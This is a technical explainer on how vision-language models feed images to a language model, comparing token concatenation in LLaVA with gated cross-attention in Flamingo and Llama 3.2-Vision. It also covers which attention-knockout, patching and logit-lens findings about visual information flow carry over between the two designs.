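# Cross-attention and token concatenation in vision-language models: which findings about information flow carry over

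## The two ways of giving an image to a language model

A vision-language model joins a language model to a vision encoder, a network that turns pictures into vectors, so that it can answer in text about an image. Developers connect the two parts in one of two main ways. In the concatenation design, which some papers call token insertion, they put the image vectors beside the word vectors in the language model's input sequence, and the model's ordinary layers process them together. In the cross-attention design, the sequence holds only text, and extra layers let the text positions take in information from the image vectors. LLaVA, an open model from academic and Microsoft researchers, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL use concatenation. DeepMind's Flamingo and Meta's Llama 3.2-Vision use cross-attention.

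Researchers have traced in which layers visual information reaches the words of the question and by what route it gets to the answer, mostly in concatenation models such as LLaVA. Cross-attention models such as Llama 3.2-Vision combine image and text through a different mechanism, so these findings may or may not apply to them.

### Inside a transformer layer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the smaller Llama 3.2-Vision model). The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions in the sequence, then a feed-forward step uses a small network to transform the information at each position separately.

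For the attention step the layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Suppose the layer is updating the word "shirt". It takes the dot product of the query of "shirt" with the key of every token that "shirt" may draw on, which gives one score per token. The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer then sums the values, each multiplied by its weight, and "shirt" receives the sum:

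Attn(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here i is the position that receives the update, j runs over the positions it may draw on, and d is the length of the query vectors. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. With two positions to draw on, scores of 2 and 0 after the division give weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. Real layers run many of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. In a language model, a token may attend only to itself and earlier tokens, because the model is trained to predict the next token.

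In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. In cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another; in these models, the queries come from the text and the keys and values from the image.

Each attention step and feed-forward step in a layer adds its output to the vector at each position instead of overwriting it. This running total, which starts as the token's initial vector, is called the residual stream. After the final layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the last input token by an output matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, which gives a score for each possible next token.

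Visual information must reach the residual stream of the last token to affect the next word. It can go there directly from the image tokens (image-to-last flow), or it can first enter the earlier text tokens (image-to-text flow) and move from them to the last token. Fusion is the point or range of layers at which visual information enters the text positions.

### One question through LLaVA-1.5

LLaVA's vision encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. It cuts a picture into square patches of 14 by 14 pixels. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the version that takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels for LLaVA-1.5, so there are 24 patches along each side and 576 in all. Each patch starts as one vector. The encoder's layers then mix information between patches, without any left-to-right restriction,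 so each patch's output vector also reflects its surroundings.

These vectors have 1,024 numbers each, but the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 needs 4,096, and they have not yet been aligned with the vectors for words. A projector changes their size and aligns them. The original LLaVA used a single matrix, W, as its projector. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) gives the operation as H = W · Z, where Z holds the encoder's features and H the resulting image tokens. LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a two-layer network. On MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions about images, that change alone raised the 7B model's score from 1323.8 to 1355.2, a small gain compared with that from better training data.

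Liu and colleagues print a convenient example: a picture of a man, and the question "What is the color of the shirt that the man is wearing?", followed by an instruction to answer in a single word or phrase. The correct reply is "Yellow". The model's input consists of the 576 image tokens and, after them, a few dozen tokens of text. *CompoDistill* (2025) has this as a formula. With x_v for the image tokens and x_t for the text tokens, the language model processes the combined sequence [x_v, x_t] and gives an answer y of K tokens the probability

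p(y₁ … y_K) = Πᵢ p(yᵢ | x_v, x_t, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Every token of the answer thus depends on the image, the question and the answer so far, and all three sit in one sequence.

The language model in the 7B version is Vicuna, which has 32 layers, against 24 in the encoder, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). In layer 1, an image token attends to the image tokens before it, and each text token attends to all 576 image tokens and to the text before it. The layer applies the same query, key and value matrices, and then the same feed-forward network, to image and text positions. Each later layer repeats this on the updated vectors. Every layer adds something to an image token's vector, so by the middle of the model it is no longer the one that the projector produced. After the last layer, the residual stream at the last token gives "Yellow" the highest score. The model appends that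 token to the sequence and runs again for the next one, until it produces a marker that ends the reply.

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the two stages in which LLaVA's developers train the model. First they freeze the weights of the encoder and the language model and train only the projector on captioned images. Then they fine-tune the language model and the projector together on questions and answers about images. For LLaVA-1.5, the two stages used 558,000 and 665,000 examples. LLaVA-1.5's language layers started as Vicuna's, but fine-tuning has adjusted them to sequences made up mostly of image tokens.

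The figure of 576 is specific to this model. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) reports up to 2,880 image tokens for LLaVA-NeXT, a successor that encodes up to five views of the picture separately. Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder turns a picture of 952 by 952 pixels into 1,156 tokens.

### The same question through Flamingo

Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, instead wanted to add vision to a large language model, Chinchilla, without disturbing anything it had learned from text. So they froze both the model and the vision encoder, and trained new layers in between.

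The picture of the man first goes through the encoder, here a convolutional network, which returns a grid of features. A module called the Perceiver Resampler then condenses the grid. Its 64 learned query vectors cross-attend to the grid and produce 64 image tokens, whatever the size of the picture. Each token is a weighted mixture drawn from the whole picture, rather than standing for one patch as a LLaVA token does, so it is harder to tell where in the picture a piece of information came from.

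The language model's own sequence contains the question and a short tag that marks where the picture belongs. Between some of the frozen layers Alayrac and colleagues inserted a new block. Let x be the residual stream at the text positions when it arrives at such a block. The block computes

y = x + tanh(a) · Attn(x, image)

z = y + tanh(b) · FF(y)

In the first line, the text vectors x supply the queries, and the 64 image tokens supply the keys and values. The block computes a weighted sum of image values for the word "shirt", multiplies it by tanh(a), and adds the result to the residual stream. The second line is a feed-forward step with its own gate. Each block learns its own two numbers, a and b. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, a gate can shrink what the block adds or reverse its sign, but it can't amplify it. After the block, z passes into the next frozen language layer, where the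 text tokens attend to one another as they did in the original model. This self-attention can move visual information from "shirt" to the last token.

Alayrac and colleagues set the gates to zero at the start of training. Since tanh(0) = 0, both lines then reduce to z = x, and the enlarged model gives exactly the same output as the original language model. The new layers start with random weights, so without a gate they would add noise to the trained network from the first step. They report that gating made training more stable and the final model better.

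A layer multiplied by zero can still learn because its gate receives a training signal from the start. The derivative of the loss with respect to a contains the factor 1 − tanh²(a), which equals 1 at a = 0. The derivative with respect to the weights inside Attn contains the factor tanh(a), which is 0 at that point, so the first training step changes only the gates. Once the gates have left zero, the attention weights begin to change as well. If reading the image did not help predict the text, training would do little to move a gate far from zero, so the trained value of a gate is sometimes worth checking, although a small gate on a large update can still matter.

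When the input contains several pictures, each text token cross-attends only to the most recent picture before it. Information from earlier pictures can still reach it through the text tokens that followed them. Alayrac and colleagues found that this restriction worked better than letting text tokens cross-attend to all earlier pictures. It also let them train on at most five pictures per sequence and test with as many as 32.

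BLIP, which a team at Salesforce published a few months before Flamingo, also uses cross-attention but arranges it differently. Its text part is based on BERT, a text transformer with twelve layers, and every layer has a cross-attention step between its self-attention and feed-forward steps. BLIP has no gates and no frozen language model, and the Salesforce team trained its image and text parts together. For question answering, a text encoder processes the question and cross-attends to the image. A separate decoder then writes the answer from the encoder's output, without direct access to the image tokens.

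### Llama 3.2-Vision

Meta released Llama 3.2-Vision in September 2024 in two sizes, with about 11 and 90 billion parameters. It appears in recent comparisons more often than any other cross-attention model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), published two months before the release, describes the general recipe for experimental versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The release announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), confirms the main points for the released models.

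*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes adding a cross-attention layer after every fourth self-attention layer of the language model. Meta's code for the 11B model, in PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.models.llama3_2_vision._model_builders*, has 32 text layers and one cross-attention layer for every four, which makes 8 cross-attention layers and 40 layers in total. A Hugging Face configuration file for a fine-tuned descendant of the 11B model, not Meta's own upload, also has eight cross-attention layers, at positions 3, 8, 13, 18, 23, 28, 33 and 38. A third party's copy of the 90B model's configuration on Hugging Face lists 100 layers, of which 20 are cross-attention layers, at positions 3, 8, 13 and so on up to 98.

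These numbers start from zero and count both kinds of layer. Layers 0, 1 and 2 are self-attention layers, layer 3 is the first that reads the image, and four self-attention layers separate each cross-attention layer from the next. The first cross-attention layer therefore comes slightly earlier than "after every fourth" suggests. The numbering matters for comparisons with LLaVA-1.5, because layer 13 of 40 in Llama 3.2-Vision is a cross-attention layer with eleven self-attention layers before it.

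The keys and values come from the 4th, 8th, 16th, 24th and 31st layers of the vision encoder, as well as its final output. (PyTorch's code lists the five layers as 3, 7, 15, 23 and 30, again counting from zero.) Meta's team included the earlier layers because they had noticed that encoders trained to match images with captions lose fine detail about where things are. They also added eight self-attention layers to the end of the encoder, bringing it to 40 transformer blocks and 850 million parameters. The model concatenates the six feature vectors for each patch, of 1,280 numbers each, into one of 7,680 and projects it to the language model's width. All cross-attention layers use the same image tokens, but each has its own key and value matrices.

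Unlike Flamingo, Llama 3.2-Vision has no resampler for still images. In Meta's training runs, images averaged 2,308 tokens, compared with 192 for the accompanying text. The released 11B model accepts up to four tiles of 560 by 560 pixels. With 14-pixel patches, that is 1,600 patches per tile and 6,400 for a four-tile image. These patches take up no positions in the text sequence. Hugging Face's *Mllama*, the documentation for this model family, gives an example prompt that opens with an image marker and continues "If I had to write a haiku for this one". Its sequence is 13 positions long, and the image accounts for only one of them, the marker.

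Each block has gates, as in Flamingo. In the source code of vLLM, a program for running language models, the cross-attention step has a gate parameter initialized to zero, and the feed-forward step has its own.

According to Meta, the language weights of Llama 3.2-Vision stayed frozen throughout the training on images. Meta updated only the image encoder and the new layers, so that developers could replace the text-only Llama 3.1 with the vision model without losing anything on text. Between pretraining on image-text pairs and fine-tuning on conversations, Meta replaced the base language model with its instruction-tuned version and kept that frozen too, so the language layers of the final chat model have never been updated on image data. In this respect Llama 3.2-Vision resembles Flamingo and differs from LLaVA-1.5. A study that compares LLaVA with Llama 3.2-Vision therefore varies the training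 of the language layers as well as the way the image enters the model.

### How common each design is

Flamingo came first, and for a while it looked like the model to imitate. That changed mostly because LLaVA needed so little data and computation to train. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on 1.2 million public examples in about a day on one machine with eight A100 processors, or roughly 200 processor-hours. Meta's model card for *Llama 3.2 11B Vision* on Hugging Face lists 245,000 processor-hours on newer H100s for the two pretraining stages, which used 6 billion image-text pairs. Much of that gap reflects how much data Meta chose to use, and a small cross-attention model need not use nearly as much computation. But a university group could rebuild LLaVA-1.5 in about a day, and it performed well. The 13B version scored 80.0 on the question-answering benchmark VQAv2, against 60.0 for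 IDEFICS-80B, an open model based on Flamingo's design, although LLaVA's training data included material from that benchmark.

In December 2025, *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) described token insertion as the dominant approach and cross-attention models as scarce. Meta also seems to have moved away from cross-attention. The vendor Future AGI reports on its blog, a secondary source, that Meta's model card for Llama 4 describes early fusion, in which one backbone processes text and image tokens from the start of training. Two studies also tested mostly models that concatenate. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) evaluated a method for discarding image tokens on LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, Video-LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, all of which concatenate. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested three models, of which only Llama 3.2 11B uses cross-attention.

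Some open models still use cross-attention. Böhle and colleagues at Kyutai released several in 2025, including one built on Helium1-2B, a text-only language model, and another made by adding cross-attention layers to a frozen Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Their layers run in parallel with self-attention inside the same transformer block, a layout that differs from those of BLIP and Flamingo. They also cite StreamChat, a video model that updates its visual keys and values at every step of the answer. Interest in cross-attention has revived for streaming video because image tokens kept out of the sequence do not accumulate in memory. The existing cross-attention models in their comparison have at most 14 billion parameters, and no widely used open release of 2026 appears to have returned to the design at the scale of Llama 3.2-Vision's 90B version. Outsiders cannot classify most closed models because the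 developers publish too little about the architecture.

### Three tools for tracing information

Attention knockout blocks chosen tokens from attending to others in chosen layers and measures how the answer changes. The experimenter sets the relevant scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weights zero. To test image-to-last flow in LLaVA-1.5, one would block the last token from attending to all 576 image tokens in, say, layers 10 to 18 and compare the probability of "Yellow" before and after. A large drop means that the model relied on that route in those layers. A small drop could mean either that the route was unimportant or that the information had already crossed in an earlier layer. Blocking also has different effects in the two designs. In self-attention, the weight that a token loses on the image shifts to the remaining tokens, since the weights must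 still add up to 1. In a cross-attention layer, a text token can attend only to image tokens, so if all of them are blocked, no tokens remain to receive the weight. The software for Llama 3.2-Vision has a separate mask for this case, which cancels the whole row of attention for that text token.

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another to test whether that changes the answer. Suppose a second picture shows the same man in a blue shirt. The experimenter runs the model on the yellow picture and stores the residual stream at the word "shirt" after layer 15, then runs it on the blue picture and overwrites the same position at the same layer with the stored vector. If the answer changes from "Blue" to "Yellow", that vector carried enough information about the colour to decide the answer. If the answer stays the same, the colour may have been somewhere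 else, or in several places, so that replacing one vector wasn't enough. The method needs pairs of inputs that differ in one respect and otherwise line up token for token, and such pairs are easier to make with text than with photographs.

The logit lens reads an intermediate state as if it were the final one. The experimenter takes the residual stream at some position after, say, layer 20, applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix, and looks at which vocabulary entries score highest. This is possible because all layers add to the same running total, so an intermediate vector has the same format as a final one. If "yellow" ranks high at the last token from layer 22 onwards, the model had probably settled on the answer by then. Early layers often give meaningless words, but the information may still be there in a form the output matrix does not pick up. The lens also shows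 only what a state contains, so testing whether the model uses that information requires knockout or patching.

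## What each design permits, worked out from its equations

The equations of the two designs rule out some routes for visual information before anyone runs an experiment. Böhle and colleagues write both designs as an update to a text token. Let x₁ … x_T be the text tokens and y₁ … y_N the tokens of an image that arrives after text position K. In Attn(u | v), the token before the bar supplies the query, and the tokens after it supply the keys and values. For a text token that follows the image, a concatenation layer computes

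xᵢ ← xᵢ + Attn(xᵢ | x₁ … x_K, y₁ … y_N, x_K₊₁ … xᵢ)

and a cross-attention layer computes

xᵢ ← xᵢ + Attn(xᵢ | y₁ … y_N)

with a gate in front of Attn in models such as Flamingo and Llama 3.2-Vision. In the concatenation design, the image tokens go through an update of their own:

yₙ ← yₙ + Attn(yₙ | x₁ … x_K, y₁ … yₙ)

The cross-attention design has no such line. In a revised version of their paper, Böhle and colleagues list five differences between the designs, and most follow from these three formulas.

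| Difference | Concatenation | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|
| Extra parameters | The language layers need no new weights | New layers bring their own query, key and value matrices |
| Joint attention and positions | Text and image tokens share one softmax and one sequence of positions | Image tokens have a softmax to themselves and take up no text positions |
| Extra layers | The existing layers read the image | Added attention steps read it, at depths the designers choose |
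| Image-token updates | Every layer rewrites the image tokens | The image tokens stay as they entered the language model |
| History of past images | Text can attend to every earlier image | Text usually attends only to the latest image |

### Weights and positions

The added layers can be large. One of Böhle and colleagues' small cross-attention models has 352 million extra parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the cross-attention layers in the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 have about 100 billion parameters.

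Separate weights also make it easier to interpret the effect of removing a single attention head. In LLaVA, the same head may attend to text in one prompt and to the image in another. If removing it hurts the answer, the cause could be lost visual information or damage to the processing of the question. A head in a cross-attention layer can attend only to image tokens, so removing it takes away only visual information.

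The positions matter because Vicuna, LLaVA's language model, rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its place in the sequence, so an attention score depends partly on how far apart two tokens are. LLaVA lists the patches row by row, which puts the bottom of the picture closest to the question. *VisiPruner* (2025), a study of models that concatenate, found that in the first layer the last token attends more to the lower half of the image tokens, possibly because they are closer. Böhle and colleagues use no position encoding in their standard cross-attention layers, so distance cannot have that effect there. Each image token's vector must already contain any information the model needs about the patch's location.

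### Image tokens that change and image tokens that stay fixed

In LLaVA, an image token can gather information from the image tokens before it and hold the result for later layers. Suppose a patch on the man's sleeve represents "yellow shirt" by layer 8, after attending to patches on his collar and chest. A question word at layer 10 could then get both the colour and the garment from this one token.

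Because the image precedes the question, the causal mask prevents image tokens from attending to question words. *ViCA* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the attention matrix into four blocks, according to whether the query and the key come from image or text. With the image first, the block in which image tokens would attend to text is zero. The patch on the sleeve therefore ends up with the same vector whatever question follows. LLaVA can compute facts about the picture at the image positions, but it has to select the relevant fact at the text positions. If text is placed before the image, image tokens can attend to it.

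In a cross-attention model, all processing of the image tokens, even the part that doesn't depend on the question, must be finished before they enter the language model. The language model then reads the tokens without updating them, as what Liu, Wu and colleagues call read-only memory. Two cross-attention layers can still extract different information from the same token because each has its own key and value matrices.

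This affects two of the three tools described earlier. An experimenter can patch a LLaVA image token after layer 15 and leave the first 15 layers undisturbed. In Llama 3.2-Vision, an image token has only one version, so replacing it changes the input to every cross-attention layer unless the experimenter restricts the replacement to chosen layers. The logit lens also fits LLaVA better, because its image tokens pass through the residual stream and end in the same format as text tokens. Llama 3.2-Vision's image tokens never enter the residual stream, so they have no intermediate states to decode.

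Fixed tokens may also explain a pattern that *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* (2025) reports for the 11B model. The paper summed the attention weights over all heads in each cross-attention layer for an image of 384 by 384 pixels, and the same image tokens drew most of the attention from one layer to the next. *VisiPruner* found a similar pattern in the shallow and deep layers of concatenation models, where the highest attention fell on the same regions whatever the instruction. In the middle layers, however, attention moved to regions relevant to the instruction. The equations are consistent with this contrast but don't imply it, because queries change from layer to layer in both designs, so a cross-attention model could shift its attention too.

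### Where text can read the image

LLaVA-1.5's 7B model has 32 layers, and its text tokens can attend to the image in all of them. In Llama 3.2-Vision 11B, they can do so in only eight layers. Meta chose this sparseness, which the cross-attention design does not require. Flamingo-3B has a cross-attention block at each of its 24 language layers, while Flamingo-9B has 10 blocks for 40 layers and Flamingo-80B has 12 for 80.

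Alayrac and colleagues tested how using fewer cross-attention blocks affects the 3B model, scoring each variant on five benchmarks relative to the best previous results. The model scored 70.7 with a block at every layer, 68.8 with one at every fourth layer, and 59.8 with a single block in the middle. A training step took 1.74 seconds with a block at every layer and 1.02 seconds with one at every fourth. A few well-spread blocks thus did nearly as well as 24, but one was clearly too few. The variants used smaller batches and shorter training than the final models, so small differences between them deserve little weight.

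The placement of the layers also means that Llama 3.2-Vision brings visual information into text positions only in cross-attention layers and moves it between those positions only in self-attention layers, whereas LLaVA can do both in the same layer. If "shirt" receives the colour at layer 38, the last cross-attention layer, only layer 39 is left to pass it to the last token. The last token can also read the image directly at layer 38, in which case no transfer between positions is needed.

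A concatenation model can read the image in every layer, but it appears to rely mainly on some of them. Liu, Wu and colleagues used TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about writing in photographs, to identify eight of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers in which reading the image matters: 0, 1, 7 to 11, and 14. When text could attend to the image only in these layers, the model kept 93.5% of its average score over four benchmarks, without retraining. When it could do so only in the other 24, it kept 63.0%. LLaVA therefore depends mainly on about as many image-reading layers as Llama 3.2-Vision has, but LLaVA's are all in the first half of the model, while Llama's are spread evenly.

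### Questions about an earlier picture

Suppose a prompt contains a picture of a man in a yellow shirt, a caption, a picture of a man in a blue shirt, and then a question about the first man's shirt. In LLaVA, the question tokens can attend to the tokens of both pictures. Flamingo's mask restricts cross-attention to the latest picture, so the question tokens can attend directly only to the picture of the man in the blue shirt.

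Flamingo can answer correctly only if the text tokens between the two pictures encode the yellow colour through cross-attention to the first picture. Self-attention can then carry the colour from those tokens to the question. But those tokens come before the question, so they must store the colour without information about what will be asked. A short caption leaves few tokens for this, and details that the earlier text didn't make relevant will probably be lost.

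Böhle and colleagues use the same route in their video models. Each frame has its own attention window. The marker tokens around the frame, which they call gist tokens, attend to it and stay in the text sequence, where later words can attend to them. Like sparse reading, the restriction to the latest image is a design choice, and they also trained a version in which the question can attend to all frames.

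### Why attention percentages do not compare

Many studies describe a model's use of an image by the share of attention that the image tokens receive. That share has different meanings in the two designs, as a small example shows. Suppose that a text token has eight keys available, four from the image and four from text. Each image key scores 1 and each text key scores 2. Under concatenation the softmax gives the image a share of

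4e¹ / (4e¹ + 4e²) = 10.9 / 40.4 ≈ 0.27

or about 7% for each image token and 18% for each text token. In a cross-attention layer the four text keys are absent. Each image token receives 25%, and the image as a whole receives 100%.

Under cross-attention, the image's share would be 100% whatever the scores. If all four image scores rose from 1 to 3, the image's share under concatenation would climb from 27% to 73%, but the cross-attention weights would not change, because a softmax depends only on differences between the scores it compares. The cross-attention weights therefore show which parts of the image the token reads, but not how much it depends on the image as a whole.

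In cross-attention, the gate controls how much the image contributes. With a = 0.3, the layer multiplies its result by tanh(0.3) ≈ 0.29 before adding it to the residual stream. If the value vectors were the same in both designs, the image would contribute 0.27 times their average under concatenation and 0.29 times under cross-attention. These contributions are nearly equal, but the attention maps would show 27% of attention on the image under concatenation and 100% under cross-attention.

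A gate is a single number for the whole layer, fixed after training, so it cannot be lower for the word "the" than for "shirt". To add little at "the", the layer has to attend to image tokens with small value vectors, or to several whose values cancel out. Böhle and colleagues' design, CASA, avoids this by including nearby text tokens, and the token itself, in the cross-attention softmax. With the scores in the example, the image would again get 27% of the attention.

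Even among concatenation models, the image's share of attention is a poor measure because it depends on the number of tokens. If every key scored the same and the text had 40 tokens, the image would get 94% of the attention with LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens and 99% with LLaVA-NeXT's 2,880. *See What You Are Told* (2025) also finds that some image tokens unrelated to the question receive high attention weights, so a heat map would mark them as important. The paper identifies these tokens, called attention sinks, by extremely large activations in a few specific dimensions of their vectors.

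The size of the added image update is a better basis for comparison. This update consists of only the image terms of the attention sum under concatenation, and the whole gated result under cross-attention. Dividing its norm by the norm of the residual stream gives a ratio with the same meaning in both designs. The ratio leaves out the gated feed-forward step that follows cross-attention in Flamingo and Llama 3.2-Vision, which can amplify or cancel what the attention step added.

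A large update need not affect the answer, so it also helps to remove the update and compare the model's predictions before and after. Liu, Wu and colleagues measured both for LLaVA's image tokens. For the size of the change they used the cosine similarity between a token's vector before and after an update. For the effect on the answer they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / p′(y) )

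where p is the model's distribution over answers and p′ is the distribution without the update. If removing an update lowered the probability of "Yellow" from 0.9 to 0.5 and raised that of "Blue" from 0.1 to 0.5, the divergence would be about 0.37. Identical distributions give 0. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention changed the image tokens considerably in layers 6 to 17, but only the changes in layers 6 to 11 mattered much for the output. The feed-forward steps changed them in layers 5 to 31 and mattered in 5 to 11. Deep in the model, LLaVA keeps rewriting image tokens with almost no effect on its answers.

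Removal also differs slightly between designs, because blocking redistributes attention weight only under concatenation. In the example, the weight of each text key rises from 18% to 25%, so the text token loses visual information and also takes in 37% more of everything else. The divergence still measures the same kind of effect in both designs, but part of the drop in a concatenation model may come from the increased text weights.

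### The gates in Flamingo-3B

A gate is a single learned number, so it may look like a measure of how much a layer relies on the image. Alayrac and colleagues plotted the absolute value of tanh(a) for the layers of Flamingo-3B throughout training. All the gates moved away from zero quickly, and the values tended to be larger in deeper layers.

They read the fast growth as a sign that all layers of the frozen language model use visual information. They are more cautious about the second pattern because the size of the activations before the gate may also vary with depth. For example, a layer with a gate of 0.6 and an attention output of length 10 adds a vector of length 6, while a layer with a gate of 0.2 and an output of length 50 adds one of length 10. Comparing only the gates would wrongly suggest that the first layer adds the larger vector.

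The same objection weakens the first reading. A gate that moves away from zero shows that the layer's output was useful in training, but that output could be a general shift towards the style of captions rather than anything specific to the picture. The plot also shows absolute values, so a layer that subtracts its output looks the same as one that adds it. Settling the matter would require measuring the size of the gated update and how removing it, layer by layer, affects the answer. An ablation roughly indicates that the gates help overall, since the 3B model's score fell from 70.7 to 66.5 without them.

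### A nine-layer window in a model with few reading layers

*Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) adapts attention knockout from work on text-only models and applies it to concatenation models. Blocking attention in a single layer may have little effect when neighbouring layers can supply the same information, so experimenters often block a window of consecutive layers and slide it through the model.

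A nine-layer window removes nine of the 32 opportunities to read the image in LLaVA-1.5-7B, or 28%. In Llama 3.2-Vision 11B, the number removed depends on where the window falls. The counts below are calculated from the layer positions in the configuration file on Hugging Face, not measured.

| Centre of window | Layers covered | Cross-attention layers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12–20 | 13, 18 |
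| 17 | 13–21 | 13, 18 |
| 18 | 14–22 | 18 |
| 19 | 15–23 | 18, 23 |
| 20 | 16–24 | 18, 23 |

Cross-attention layers are five apart, and a nine-layer window extends four layers to either side of its centre. A window centred on a cross-attention layer therefore blocks reading at only that layer, while a window centred anywhere else blocks it at two. Near the ends of the stack, the window is cut short and may contain only one cross-attention layer in either case.

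When the experimenter blocks only attention to the image, sliding the window over all 40 centres also gives much less resolution than it appears to, because it produces only 15 different experiments. For example, windows centred on layers 14, 15, 16 and 17 all block the same two cross-attention layers, so they must give identical results. A plotted curve would have a step at each cross-attention layer rather than a smooth profile.

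Blocking a window of layers leaves at least six of the eight cross-attention layers able to read the image, and because the image tokens do not change, a later layer can read the same features again. A small drop in Llama 3.2-Vision is therefore weaker evidence that a stretch of layers is unimportant than the same drop in LLaVA. Blocking all eight cross-attention layers at once, or every pair of them, would be a fairer test. The window also covers seven or eight self-attention layers, so in Llama 3.2-Vision it blocks the flow between text tokens much more thoroughly than the flow from the image.

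These counts depend on the exact spacing between cross-attention layers. If it were four, as the phrase "every 4th layer" in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* might suggest, a window centred on one cross-attention layer would contain three such layers.

### Which LLaVA findings could have a counterpart

From the equations, one would expect the following of a cross-attention model such as Llama 3.2-Vision.

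- Visual information can still reach the answer in two steps, first from the image into the words of the question and then to the last token. The first step needs a cross-attention layer and the second a later self-attention layer.
- Most of the useful reading may happen in a narrow range of depths, as Liu, Wu and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5. In Llama 3.2-Vision, blocking attention to the image cannot locate that range more precisely than the five-layer spacing allows.
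- The regions that receive attention may depend on the question, as in the middle layers that *VisiPruner* describes, because the queries come from the text. The stable attention patterns in the 11B model count somewhat against this.
- Image tokens cannot accumulate results inside the language model. If a LLaVA experiment finds a fact stored in a rewritten image token, the nearest counterpart would be in the vision encoder or at a text position.
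- *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024) found, across nine models, "visual heads" that reliably focus on image tokens. Every head in a cross-attention layer does this by construction, so a counterpart would have to be defined by the effect of removing the head.
- Attention sinks among the image tokens are possible in both designs. They might be more useful under cross-attention, where a text token that needs nothing from the image must still distribute all its attention over it.
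- In a model with Flamingo's mask, blocking attention to the text between two pictures should remove all knowledge of the first picture from a question placed after the second. The same block in LLaVA should do much less damage.

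## Blocking attention in short-answer questions: LLaVA and Llama 3.2-Vision

Two research groups have used attention knockout to trace how image information moves through a model that answers in a word or two. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (CVPR 2025) studied LLaVA in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*. Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2025) later presented what they describe as the first systematic analysis of Llama 3.2-Vision, in *Tracing Information Flow in LLaMA Vision*. Both groups found that image information reaches the words of the question before the model forms its answer, but they differ on how many steps this takes and when the steps happen.

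### The LLaVA experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested four models: LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and LLaVA-NeXT built on Vicuna-7B and on Llama 3 8B. All four use the same CLIP encoder. The 13B model has 40 layers and the others have 32. The numbers below are for the 13B model unless stated otherwise.

The questions are of six types chosen from GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs in which boxes mark the position of each object.

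| Type | Questions | What an example asks | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChooseAttr | 1,000 | Whether a door is made of wood or metal | Wood |
| ChooseCat | 1,000 | Whether the bed or the door has stripes | Bed |
| ChooseRel | 964 | Whether the door is to the right or left of the bed | Right |
| CompareAttr | 570 | What a bike and a dog have in common | Color |
| LogicalObj | 991 | Whether any women or men are running | No |
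| QueryAttr | 1,000 | Where in the picture the dog is | Left |

The experiments used only question types or subtypes on which the 13B model was more than 80% accurate, and within those, only questions it answered correctly. This excluded most open questions. For example, the model was 53% accurate on open questions about relations between objects.

For each layer in turn, they blocked one path in the nine layers centred on it and recorded the probability of the model's original answer before (p₁) and after (p₂):

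change = (p₂ − p₁) / p₁ × 100

If "Yellow" fell from 0.9 to 0.36, the change would be −60%.

The first experiments blocked the last token's attention to different parts of the input. Blocking its attention to itself changed almost nothing. Blocking its attention to the question tokens in a window of middle layers lowered the probability on all six question types, by up to about 30% on ChooseAttr. Blocking its attention to the image tokens had little effect, apart from a slight drop on QueryAttr.

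Image information must therefore reach the answer mostly through the question tokens, and blocking their attention to the image produced large drops in probability at two depths. With the window centred on layers 0 to 4, the probability fell by about 60% on average over all six question types. With the window around layer 10, it fell by about 21% on average for the three Choose types and QueryAttr, and by less for CompareAttr and LogicalObj. Each window reaches four layers to either side, so the drop around layer 10 could come from anywhere between layers 6 and 14. The layers that Liu, Wu and colleagues found important for reading the image in the 7B model fall into roughly the same two groups.

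Zhang and colleagues used the GQA boxes to separate the patches containing an object named in the question from the rest. Blocking the other patches caused most of the early drop, and blocking the object patches caused most of the drop around layer 10. They conclude that the question tokens first receive general information about the whole scene and then details of the relevant objects. Some CLIP patches have unusually large vectors and hold global rather than local information, which could have blurred this division. Removing those patches, about 3.3 of the 576 per image, did not change the results.

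They also applied the logit lens to the last token. Around the middle of the model, the probability of the correct answer in lowercase rose from near zero to between 20% and 70%, depending on the question type. It then fell, and the capitalised form replaced it in later layers. The model seems to compute the answer (e.g. "wood") about halfway through and capitalise it ("Wood") in some of the remaining layers.

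### How the picture picks out an answer option

Questions of the three Choose types contain both the right answer and a wrong one, so Zhang and colleagues could test the two options separately. On ChooseAttr and ChooseCat, blocking the flow of information from the image to the right option caused much more of the drop around layer 10 than blocking the flow to the wrong option. The last token then took information mainly from the options, and little directly from the rest of the question. Blocking its attention to the wrong option raised the probability of the right answer.

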